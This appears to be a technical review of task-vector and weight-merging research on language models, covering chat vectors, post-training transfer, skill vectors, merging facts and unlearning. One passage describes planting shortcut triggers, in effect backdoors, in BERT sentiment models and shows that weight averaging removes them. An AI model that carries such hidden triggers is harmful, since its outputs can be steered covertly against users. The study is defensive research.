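Developers often want to combine two kinds of training that took place in separate copies of the same base model. One copy has learned new material, such as a language or a set of documents, and the other has learned a skill, such as holding a conversation. If Δ_K and Δ_S are the two weight differences, then

(θ_base + Δ_K) + Δ_S = (θ_base + Δ_S) + Δ_K = θ_base + Δ_K + Δ_S

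Adding the skill to the updated model gives the same network as adding the knowledge to the skilled model. An experiment that moves a chat skill into a Chinese-language model can therefore equally be described as moving Chinese into a chat model.

The identity holds only for differences that are already fixed. When one kind of training follows the other, the order can matter, as two of the studies below show.

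### Chat training in a new language

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this addition to build chat models for languages other than English. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then subtracted the original Llama 2 from Llama 2-chat, its post-trained version, and added the difference (the chat vector) to the Chinese model. For comparison, they finetuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 prompts and answers generated by GPT-4.

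GPT-4 also rated each model's answers to 80 translated questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows these ratings, the share of replies to prompts about insults that were unsafe, and the share of replies in Chinese across all the safety prompts.

| Model | Rating | Unsafe replies (insults) | Replies in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then finetuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 99.9% |
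| Chinese pretraining + chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 62.6% |
| Chinese pretraining, then finetuning + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2-chat, then Chinese pretraining and finetuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 99.9% |

The last two models received the same kinds of training, but adding the chat vector at the end worked better than training the chat model on Chinese. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese training made Llama 2-chat lose some of its chat ability. In one example, only the model with the added vector remembered an instruction from earlier in the conversation, although its Chinese finetuning data contained no multi-turn conversations.

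The chat vector mainly makes the host's Chinese usable in conversation. Its effect on safety looks more like new behaviour, since neither Chinese pretraining nor the GPT-4 examples had taught the model to handle insults safely. The vector also worked with a Korean version of Llama 2, which was rated 6.08, compared with 4.15 for ordinary finetuning.

But adding the vector also made the model tend to answer in English. The problem was worse in Chinese-LLaMA, another 13B model, which answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese after the addition. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but the model's rating fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and its rate of unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model was finetuned on Chinese instructions before the addition, half the vector fixed the language problem without these drawbacks. Because a single coefficient scales the whole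 vector, lowering it weakens the useful changes along with the tendency to answer in English.

Huang and colleagues also report that adding the vector did not erase knowledge, citing a 7B model's score on a Chinese exam, which went from 25.9% to 26.9%. But guessing on the exam's four-option questions gives 25%, so it could hardly have detected a loss. The ratings give better evidence for language ability. Chinese finetuning lowered the 7B model's rating on English questions to 1.64, while the version with the chat vector scored 7.04 in English and 6.58 in Chinese.

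### Carrying post-training over to a new version

When a company releases a new version of a base model, it normally has to repeat the post-training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested whether the old post-training could be reused. They subtracted base Llama 3.0 8B from its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to base Llama 3.1 8B, on the assumption that post-training changes both versions in nearly the same way:

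θ_3.1,post − θ_3.1 ≈ θ_3.0,post − θ_3.0

They also moved the 3.1 difference back to 3.0. The benchmarks in the table cover school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
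| 3.0 base + 3.1 difference | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| 3.1 base + 3.0 difference | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The two base models score almost the same, so the differences between the post-trained models' scores come mostly from post-training. On MATH, each combined model scores much closer to the Instruct model that supplied the weight difference than to the one built on its own base. The weight difference therefore seems to transfer a particular level of mathematical skill.

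Lin and colleagues emphasise that moving the 3.0 difference to 3.1 raised the GPQA score by 10.7 points. Some of this gain may come from giving answers in a form that the scorer can read, since the base model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options. The large gains on IFEval likewise show that the model now follows instructions, while its score on MMLU, which depends more on stored knowledge, fell slightly.

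In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on instructions in one of three languages and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, this raised accuracy from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but lowered it from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the finetuned 3.0 model, which scored 29.0%, so there was little to gain from transferring the older training.

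To find out how close two versions must be, the researchers used five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the early, middle and final parts of pretraining. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from the middle and end of midtraining, which included more mathematical and scientific text. The researchers finetuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added the resulting weight differences, Δ₁ to Δ₅, to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

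| Host | Alone | + Δ₁ | + Δ₂ | + Δ₃ | + Δ₄ | + Δ₅ | Finetuned itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

A common ancestor does not guarantee that skills will transfer between models. All five checkpoints come from one training run, yet adding Δ₁ to checkpoint 5 destroyed most of its ability. Transfer between checkpoints 4 and 5, however, worked about as well as finetuning the host.

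Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two versions are close together and linearly connected. They infer this from the transfer results but do not measure the loss along the lines between versions. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because Δ₃ helped checkpoint 5 while Δ₅ did not help checkpoint 3, and the distance is the same in both directions. The researchers add that stronger hosts make better use of a transferred difference.

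In another test, they added the full post-training difference from the finished OLMo 2 to checkpoint 3, which had not been through midtraining. This improved instruction following much more than mathematical ability. The checkpoint's IFEval score rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the 75.6 of OLMo 2 Instruct, but its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, compared with 85.3 for OLMo 2 Instruct. Post-training evidently relied on mathematical ability gained in midtraining, and the added difference did not contain that ability.

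Even an unsuccessful transfer can be a good starting point for training. Checkpoint 5 with Δ₁ scored 19.6, but after further finetuning it reached 78.6, about three points more than checkpoint 5 finetuned without the transfer. The comparison somewhat favours the transfer, because Δ₁ comes from an earlier finetuning run.

### Reasoning vectors

The differences so far came from complete post-training or from supervised finetuning. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 trained on GSM8K problems, one with supervised finetuning (SFT) and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question. The reasoning vector is

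v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

The subtraction should cancel what both models learned from the problems. What remains depends on how the GRPO model was trained, and the paper describes this in two different ways. If GRPO training started from the SFT model, v contains only the reinforcement learning step. If GRPO and SFT were separate runs, v equals τ_GRPO − τ_SFT, and adding v to a host model also subtracts the effect of supervised finetuning.

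Zbeeb and colleagues added the vector, with a coefficient of 1, to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. They tested the resulting models with and without the prompt "Think step by step".

| Benchmark and model | Host | + vector | + vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval (programming), 1.5B | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
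| HumanEval, 7B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| BigBenchHard (logic and other puzzles), 1.5B | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% |
| BigBenchHard, 7B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

The last column mixes the effects of the vector and the prompt, since the unmodified host did not get the prompt. The column before it is a fairer test and shows gains of 2 to 4 points on GSM8K and HumanEval. The much larger gain on BigBenchHard appeared only in the small model, which started near chance. All results come from single runs.

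Subtracting the vector from the 1.5B model lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 33.4%. The authors take this as evidence that the vector represents reasoning ability, but subtracting a random vector of the same size might also have lowered accuracy. The control that Ilharco and colleagues used for subtraction would have helped test this.

A vector trained on maths improved programming by 1.8 points, and one trained on programming improved maths by 2.1. These small gains fit the idea that the vector makes the host apply existing abilities more consistently. They do not show that it adds a reasoning method the host lacked, especially since the host was already instruction-tuned.

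### Parametric Skill Transfer

A model finetuned on a document may still fail to answer questions about it when the document is absent from the prompt. Reinforcement learning on such questions can help, but repeating it for every new document is expensive. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, proposed doing it once and reusing the change. Their method, Parametric Skill Transfer, begins with a set of source documents. They finetune a model on the documents, then continue with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers from memory. The skill vector is

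v = θ_RL − θ_SFT

Both models contain the finetuning on the source documents, so the subtraction removes it. To use the vector, one finetunes the original model on new target documents and adds v:

θ_final = θ_target,SFT + λv

Tang and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout. No reinforcement learning takes place on the target documents.

A vector from one batch of documents might contain habits that suit only that batch. The researchers therefore repeat the process on several batches. In round k, they finetune the original model on a new batch, add the vector from the previous round, and continue with reinforcement learning:

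θ_start,k = θ_SFT,k + v_(k−1)

v_k = θ_RL,k − θ_SFT,k

If δ_k is the change that reinforcement learning makes in round k, these equations give v_k = v_(k−1) + δ_k. The final vector is the sum of changes made while the model held different sets of facts.

The first test used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model had to learn the passages through finetuning and then answer questions without seeing the passages again. The main competitor was SEAL, which trains a model to write better finetuning data for itself. The table gives accuracy after the model learned one passage at a time, 200 passages together, or 2,067 together.

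| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
| Passages and synthetic text | 39.7% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Passages and synthetic text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 58.2% | 46.4% |
| Passages and synthetic text + skill vector | 56.9% | 58.7% | 49.2% |

The skill vector beat SEAL by 9.9 points with one passage at a time, but by only half a point with 200 passages, where finetuning on text written by GPT-4.1 did slightly better than both. The vector improved on its direct baseline (the second row) in every setting.

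The vector came from other passages, so it can't have supplied the facts in the test passages. It must have helped the model use knowledge from finetuning or pretraining. But GPT-4.1 judged the answers during reinforcement learning and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from writing answers in a way that GPT-4.1 accepts. Adding the vector to a model that had not learned the passages would show how much of the gain depends on having learned them.

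LooGLE, the second test, uses documents that average more than 21,000 tokens. Finetuning alone gave 30.1% accuracy, and adding a vector from two rounds of five source documents raised this to 38.1%. In ToolBench, the model had to call software tools after seeing only their names, so it had to remember how each one worked. A vector trained on film-related tools raised the average success rate in 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved.

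In one ToolBench example, a user asked the finetuned model and the model with the skill vector to download a post from a private Instagram account. Both called the right tool and received an error. The finetuned model then tried tools that did not exist, while the model with the skill vector told the user that the account was private. The vector seems to have supplied a way of responding to errors that the finetuned model lacked.

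Repeated rounds helped in some settings. On single SQuAD passages, two rounds of 50 documents gave 56.9%, while one round of 100 gave 49.9%. With 200 passages, the two scores were almost equal. On LooGLE, splitting ten source documents into five rounds of two worked best, and ten rounds of one worked worst.

The researchers also compared ways of combining the skill with new documents, using ten LooGLE documents.

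| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finetune on the target documents | 32.9% |
| Take the source RL model and finetune it on the target documents | 30.3% |
| Add v to the original model, then finetune on the target documents | 36.5% |
| Finetune on the target documents, then add v | 44.6% |
| Finetune and use reinforcement learning on the target documents (100 steps) | 46.2% |

The third and fourth procedures use the same vector and documents, so they would produce identical models if finetuning made the same change in both. The gap of 8.1 points shows that finetuning after the addition makes a different change, one that works less well with the skill. Reinforcement learning in the last procedure took 91 minutes per document on eight GPUs, and the transferred vector came close to its accuracy with much less compute.

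### What near-zero cosine similarity shows

Tang and colleagues attribute the method's success to the geometry of the two updates. They measured the cosine similarity between weight differences in each matrix. The table shows averages over all matrices for LooGLE.

| Updates compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| SFT and RL, same documents | −0.0018 |
| SFT on source documents, RL on target documents | −0.0007 |
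| SFT on target documents, RL on source documents | −0.0011 |
| SFT and SFT, different documents | 0.031 |
| RL and RL, different documents | 0.026 |

They conclude from the near-zero values in the first three rows that knowledge and skill occupy separate subspaces of the weights. They include the comparison between two SFT updates because random updates would also be nearly orthogonal. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical random cosine is about 0.0002, and the 0.031 between the two SFT updates is more than a hundred times larger. This suggests that two SFT updates share a small but real component, while an SFT update and an RL update do not.

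However, that component is very small, since a cosine of 0.031 means that only about 0.1% of one update's squared length lies along the other. Near-zero similarity does not by itself show that updates occupy separate subspaces, because updates from two batches of documents also have near-zero similarity. The similarity between RL updates is even lower, which is surprising if the method extracts one general skill direction, though different directions may produce the same skill.

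Cosine similarity also compares two particular updates, not the subspaces in which they lie. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but belong to the same plane. To connect orthogonal updates with separate effects, Tang and colleagues calculate the expected overlap between what two updates, A and B, add to a layer's output. For an input x, these additions are xA and xB, and

E[(xA) · (xB)] = Tr(ABᵀC), where C = E[xᵀx]

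Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, C is a multiple of the identity matrix and the overlap is proportional to the dot product of A and B. Normalisation layers control the size of each input but don't ensure that inputs vary equally in every direction.

A small example shows why this assumption matters. Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1, and B the one with entries 1 and −1. Their cosine similarity is zero. For the input (1, 0), both add (1, 0), so their effects are identical. For (0, 1), A adds (0, 1) and B adds (0, −1), which cancel. The overlap is zero only when averaged equally over the two inputs, so if a model's inputs mostly resemble (1, 0), A and B will have similar effects on most of them.

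Later layers can combine two updates even if their effects within a layer are orthogonal, as in the function a · b · x. The transfer results are therefore better evidence that the skill can be separated from the source documents than the cosines are.

### Adding several skills at once

In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested adding several skills to one host. The host was Llama 2 7B finetuned on 275,000 general instructions, from which they had removed most examples of science, coding and safety refusals. They finetuned the original Llama 2 separately on each of these skills and added the task vectors to the host. They multiplied each vector by the number of examples for that skill divided by the number of general examples, which is about 0.22 for science, 0.24 for safety and 0.57 for coding.

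| Added to the host | General | Science | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 |
| Science | 50.3 | 34.8 | 36.1 | 50.9 |
| Safety | 50.3 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 89.3 |
| Coding | 51.0 | 24.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| Science and safety | 50.8 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 89.1 |
| Science and coding | 51.3 | 32.1 | 45.5 | 49.5 |
| Safety and coding | 52.1 | 18.8 | 45.2 | 85.0 |
| All three | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 |

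General ability, coding and safety held up fairly well when all three vectors were combined, but science did not. The science vector alone raised the science score by 7.0 points, but adding all three vectors left it 1.2 points below the original host's score.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between the coding and safety vectors. Separately, these vectors lower the science score by 2.9 and 2.2 points, so together they should lower it by 5.1 if their effects added. The actual drop was 9.0. For the pairs that include science, the combined effect was within about a point of the sum of the separate effects. Two vectors can therefore damage a third skill that neither was trained on, and testing only the skills being added would miss this. Adding the science vector last would not help, because the order of addition does not change the result.

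The science and coding vectors improved abilities that the host already had to some extent. The safety vector came closer to supplying a new behaviour, because the researchers had removed refusals from the host's training. They also retrained the model on all the data together, which gave better scores for science (39.2), coding (57.9) and safety (95.0). However, the retrained model answered only 37.2% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, compared with 93.2% for the model with three added vectors.

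## Combining and removing separately learned facts

A skill such as answering politely affects responses to many inputs, and the model receiving the skill often has some of it already. A fact affects fewer inputs, and a model that loses the name of an actor's co-star can't recover it from anything else it has learned. Facts may therefore be harder to combine than skills, but experiments on this question are hard to compare without separating those that average weights from those that add them.

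### Averaging and addition

Suppose that K models come from the same base and have the task vectors τ₁, …, τ_K. Averaging their weights gives

θ_avg = θ_base + (1/K) Σₖ τₖ

while full-strength addition gives

θ_sum = θ_base + Σₖ τₖ

Averaging two models halves each task vector, and averaging six leaves a sixth of each. Now suppose that every task vector consists of a change s that all the models share and a change uₖ of its own. Then

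θ_avg = θ_base + s + (1/K) Σₖ uₖ

θ_sum = θ_base + Ks + Σₖ uₖ

Averaging donor models keeps the weight change they all share at full strength but shrinks the changes unique to each donor. Adding the donors' changes together avoids that shrinkage but multiplies the shared change. If an averaged model loses a fact that only one donor had learned, averaging may simply have made that donor's change too small.

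### What averaging keeps

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, used averaging throughout. They finetuned copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and planted a different shortcut in part of each model's training data. For one shortcut, they inserted two special tokens into a review, and their order determined the label. Each model learned the ordinary task and also learned its own shortcut with over 95% accuracy.

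Averaging the weights of two models with different shortcuts removed both shortcuts and left accuracy on ordinary reviews intact. When the two models shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the shared shortcut survived with a small loss. An average of six models, each with a different shortcut, scored close to chance on the shortcuts but did better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. A single model trained on the combined data kept most of the shortcuts. Zaman and colleagues found that shared knowledge tends to depend on similar weights in different models and unshared knowledge on different weights, which fits the division into s and uₖ.

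In another experiment, on memorised text, the researchers finetuned GPT-2 three times, each time on a set of 3,000 packed sequences of news articles. All three sets shared 1,000 sequences. They measured memorisation with a score that compares how likely a passage is under the original GPT-2 and under the tested model. The original model scores 1, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

| Model | Unshared articles | Shared articles | Perplexity on new articles |
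|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| Finetuned model, own articles | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3–35.8 |
| Finetuned model, another model's articles | 1.48–1.50 | – | 35.3–35.8 |
| Average of the three | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| One model trained on all articles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 27.5 |

The averaged model retained the shared articles almost perfectly and the unshared ones only partly. Zaman and colleagues therefore suggest protecting personal information by splitting a dataset, training a model on each part and averaging the models. But the averaged model's score of 0.66 is far below the 1.5 of finetuned models that never saw the articles, so it would still reveal a good deal about the data its source models were trained on.

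Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, tested the same idea on images, with tighter control over what the models shared. They pretrained a classifier to 61.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They then continued training on two tasks that used the same pictures with a 5 × 5 pixel patch in one corner that revealed the class. The patch had a different colour for each class in one task, and a different pattern of black and white noise for each class in the other. Only half the training pictures had the patch, so the models had a reason to keep using the rest of the image.

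The finetuned models scored above 98.5% on pictures with their own cue. As the weights moved from a colour model toward a noise model, sensitivity to the colour cue fell sharply, and the same happened to the noise cue in the other direction. When both models had learned the colour cue, accuracy stayed high at every point between their weights. Accuracy on pictures without any patch also stayed high.

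The researchers compared models trained in parallel, both from the pretrained network, with models trained in sequence, where the second started from the first. Sequential training preserved the cues better, although unshared cues still faded quickly. It also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures to 62.7% partway along the line, above both ends. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If the first model is θ_base + τ₁ and further training adds δ, their average is

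θ_base + τ₁ + ½δ

so only the second change shrinks. All these results are means of three runs, and they held when the researchers reversed the order of the cues. They confirm the earlier finding in a different kind of network, but because both studies used averaging, neither shows what happens to unshared knowledge at full strength.

### Two writers, one model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, tested averaging and addition on the same facts. Their main aim was to update compressed models without changing the released file. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and every value within an interval rounds to the same code. They kept each weight within its interval during finetuning, so rounding the updated weights always gives back the original codes.

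This also lets several "writers" share a model. If two writers each use at most half of the available interval, the sum of their updates stays inside it. The limit applies during training, so each writer learns to store its facts within half the interval, and the merge then adds both updates without scaling them down.

The researchers split a collection of real facts into medical and non-medical facts, and trained a separate update to Qwen3-1.7B on each set. The table shows the share of facts that the model recalled before and after merging. The last column gives perplexity (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage. The released model scores 28.5.

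| Training and merge | Recall before | Recall after | Worse-off writer | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, averaged | 94.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% | 40.8 |
| Full range, added, then clipped to the interval | 94.4% | 62.3% | 50.9% | 94.6 |
| Half range, added | 92.1% | 67.1% | 60.8% | 106.2 |
| Separate matrices, added | 94.0% | 69.4% | 55.7% | 110.8 |
| Half range with inertness training, added | 92.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% | 29.6 |

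The first two rows use the same trained updates, so they give the fairest comparison of the two operations. Addition kept three times as many facts as averaging, even though clipping changed 208 million weights. But addition also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

The 86.6% in the last row required an extra training step. Liu, Lu and colleagues penalised each writer's update for changing the model's predictions on general Wikipedia text, so that the update would have little effect outside its own facts. This raised recall after the merge by almost 20 points over the same method without the penalty, and it prevented most of the damage to ordinary prediction. The difference between 86.6% and 20.5% therefore combines the effects of the penalty, the narrower range and the merging method.

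The fourth row tests whether facts disappear because two updates change the same weights. Recall still fell by about 25 points when each writer changed a separate set of layers. The updates interfere because the network's output depends on both sets of weights together. In the function a · b · x, for example, changes to a and b multiply. To measure this interference, the researchers attached one writer's update alone and recorded how much it changed the model's predictions on the other writer's prompts. Inertness training reduced this change to about a tenth of its original size.

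Synthetic facts were much harder to combine. They all used the same sentence template with different names, so an update that responded to one writer's sentences also responded to the other's. With two writers, recall fell from 56.4% to 24.9% after averaging and to 30.6% after addition with clipping. Half-range updates did worse than averaging, with recall falling from 40.3% to 20.3%. Full-strength addition therefore helps most when the donors' facts are written in different kinds of sentences.

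Merging more writers also made the problem worse. Four inert writers recalled 93.6% of their real facts before merging and 50.7% afterwards. The two with the most training sentences (508 and 432) each kept 56%, while those with 156 and 68 sentences kept 3% and 24%. The number of training sentences alone doesn't explain why the writer with 68 kept more than the one with 156. Four writers trained without inertness kept nothing after merging, and eight inert writers kept only 2.4%.

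Training the writers in rounds helped. In each round, every writer started from the current merged model and trained a new update, and the researchers averaged the updates into the model. A writer could then repair facts that the last merge had damaged. With the same total amount of training, two writers on the real facts reached 79.7% after three rounds without inertness training. Four writers reached 63.9% after five of six shorter rounds, whereas they had kept no facts when each used a quarter of the range and the researchers added the updates once.

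These merging results come from one technical report on one small model, and no independent group has replicated them. They show that, under favourable conditions, two sets of facts can coexist in a model after the weights encoding them are added together, but they are weak evidence about how many sets a larger model could hold.

### Merged memory models

Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *MEMO*. Their system stores a collection of documents in the weights of a "memory model", which a second language model queries for information. They wanted to add new documents without retraining on the old ones. They split the books and film scripts of NarrativeQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, into two halves, generated about 640,000 question-and-answer pairs from each, and finetuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each half.

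Of the 14 ways tested to merge the two copies, the best used TIES, which keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, decides whether each weight's combined change should be positive or negative, and averages the remaining changes with that sign. This shrinks fewer changes than plain averaging because a change kept in only one vector stays at full size.

| Memory model | Accuracy with Qwen2.5-32B asking | Accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash asking | Training time |
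|---|---|---|---|
| Best merge | 15.8% | 34.5% | 48 hours |
| Retrained on both halves | 26.9% | 53.6% | 72 hours |

The training times are for a machine with eight H100 processors. Merging took a third less time than retraining but lost about 40% of the retrained model's accuracy. The worst merge scored 7.9% on questions from Qwen. Quek and colleagues picked the best of the 14 merges after seeing the scores, so the best merge's score is probably somewhat optimistic.

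They also claim that the merged model still beats every retrieval system they tested (systems that search the documents instead of storing them in weights). This is true with Gemini as the querying model, where the best retrieval system scored 26.6%. It is false with Qwen, where two retrieval systems scored 20.6% and 21.4%, well above the merged model. Like the multi-writer experiment, this is a single unreplicated result, based on 293 questions about ten documents.

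Broader kinds of learning can combine better. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2025) combined versions of Llama 3 8B that had each been further pretrained on finance, mathematics or Japanese. Adding scaled task vectors for finance and mathematics produced a model that scored more than two points higher, on average across 18 financial tasks, than the better of the two models it combined. Adding the Japanese task vector as well lowered the overall score. These tasks measure general competence, so a model could do well on them even after losing many individual facts.

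### Why a small change can erase a fact

Liu, Lu and colleagues propose that memorised facts are fragile because they win by a small margin. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. With only two possible answers, the margin m is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, and the probability of the right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

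The model prefers the right answer when the margin m is positive. Suppose the margin is b in the base model, and training changes it by u in the first donor and by v in the second. If these effects add, the margin is b + u in the first donor, b + u + v after addition, and b + (u + v)/2 after averaging. The table gives four invented cases, with the probability of the right answer in brackets.

| Fact | b | u | v | First donor | Added | Averaged |
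|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak interference | −2 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | −0.75 (32%) |
| Strong interference | −2 | 3 | −1.5 | 1 (73%) | −0.5 (38%) | −1.25 (22%) |
| Base model almost knew it | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 (92%) | 1 (73%) | 0.25 (56%) |
| Both donors learned it | −2 | 3 | 3 | 1 (73%) | 4 (98%) | 1 (73%) |

A fact that only one donor learned survives addition but not averaging when interference is weak, and survives neither when interference is strong. A fact that both donors learned survives either way. Even without interference, an average of K models keeps an unshared fact only if u is more than K times the original deficit, so forgetting should increase with the number of models averaged.

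The example also suggests why accuracy can fall abruptly. In the first row, the margin rises steadily from −2 to 1 as the weights move from the base model toward the donor, but the answer changes only when the margin crosses zero, two thirds of the way along. Measures without such a threshold should change more gradually, which may be why Zaman and colleagues found that shortcuts vanished while memorised articles only faded.

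The explanation for the multi-writer experiment's results has been only partly tested. Measurements of how updates affect each other's prompts show that interference occurs, but not that the lost facts had small margins. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, offer independent evidence. They gave Llama 3.2 3B multiple-choice questions about people and other entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset. For each of 824 questions the model got wrong, they trained a LoRA adapter on the entity's Wikipedia page. This corrected 639 of the answers, each with its own adapter.

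The researchers then merged each adapter several times with 50 randomly chosen others and counted how often the model still answered that adapter's question correctly. Facts survived most often when the base model had been closest to the right answer, measured by the gap in probability between its most likely option and the correct one. Training had also raised the probability of the right answer more for these facts. Both should leave the right answer with a larger margin over the other options after training. The size of the weight change had almost no correlation with survival.

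Facts that had survived every previous merge also survived when their adapters were combined with those for more fragile facts, which suggests that survival depends more on the fact itself than on the facts it is merged with. Similarly, in Mistral 7B, merging reduced performance less on tasks that the base model already did well.

This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not vary a fact's margin while holding everything else fixed, and some of the surviving facts may have required little finetuning. Averaging 51 adapters leaves each at about 2% of its strength, yet in a comparison on Qwen2.5 3B, plain averaging produced more facts that survived every merge than the more elaborate methods did. The model was probably already so close to getting those facts right that almost any finetuning would have been enough. A more direct test would measure each fact's margin before merging and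 use it to predict which answers will change.

### Chaining facts from different donors

A merged model can recall two donors' facts one at a time more easily than it can use them together. Suppose one donor learns that a film's director is Anna, and the other learns that Anna was born in Oslo. To work out where the film's director was born, the merged model has to retrieve "Anna" from one update and use it to find "Oslo" in the other.

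Liu, Lu and colleagues found that a model chained facts from separate sentences about twice as often when a single update had taught both as when it had learned comparable facts in pretraining. Their merging experiment scored facts individually, so it does not show whether a model can also chain facts from different updates. If each fact independently had an 86.6% chance of surviving the merge, both would survive in 75% of cases. With four writers, where the chance was 50.7%, both would survive in 26%. Chaining could fail more often, because the first answer also has to reach the part of the network that retrieves the second. The film experiments showed that a model may retrieve a fact only at the last word, which could be too late to use it to retrieve another.

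In Quek and colleagues' system, the questioning model could query the memory model for the director first and then for Anna's birthplace, so a correct answer would not show that the merged weights had connected the two facts. A test of chaining inside the network would have to give the merged model the whole question at once, allow no written intermediate steps, and compare the model with one that learned both facts in the same training run.

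### Removing facts

Subtraction removes a fact exactly if someone has kept the update that installed it and nothing has changed the model since. For two updates added to the same base,

(θ_base + τ₁ + τ₂) − τ₁ = θ_base + τ₂

Removing the first writer's update leaves the model that would have existed without that writer. Liu, Lu and colleagues treat this as an advantage of keeping updates separate. Training in rounds loses this advantage, because each writer's later updates depend on the averaged weights from earlier rounds.

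A fact learned in pretraining has no separate update to subtract, but one can finetune the model on the fact and subtract the resulting change in weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction worked poorly for image tasks that CLIP already did well, so it may also work poorly for facts the model already knows well. Subtraction can also damage related knowledge, as it did in Li and colleagues' test with the Harry Potter books.

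Subtraction can also make the model answer wrongly without removing the fact. In the two-answer example, if subtraction moves a fact's margin from 2 to −2, the probability of the right answer falls from 88% to 12%, but reversing the model's choice still recovers the fact, as in Li and colleagues' test with coloured digits. To remove the fact, subtraction would have to return the margin to the value it would have had if the model had never learned the fact, and that value is usually unknown.

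Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular training data from a model, mostly uses further training instead of subtraction. It has proved hard to do this without damaging the model's other abilities. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) examined negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, NPO reduced a score for the model's remaining usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11.

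The researchers attribute this damage partly to training against every word of an answer. In a sentence about where an author was born, only the city may need to be removed, while words such as "was" and "in" appear in many other sentences. The researchers used GPT-4 to mark the unwanted words and applied NPO only to those, but usefulness still fell by 74%.

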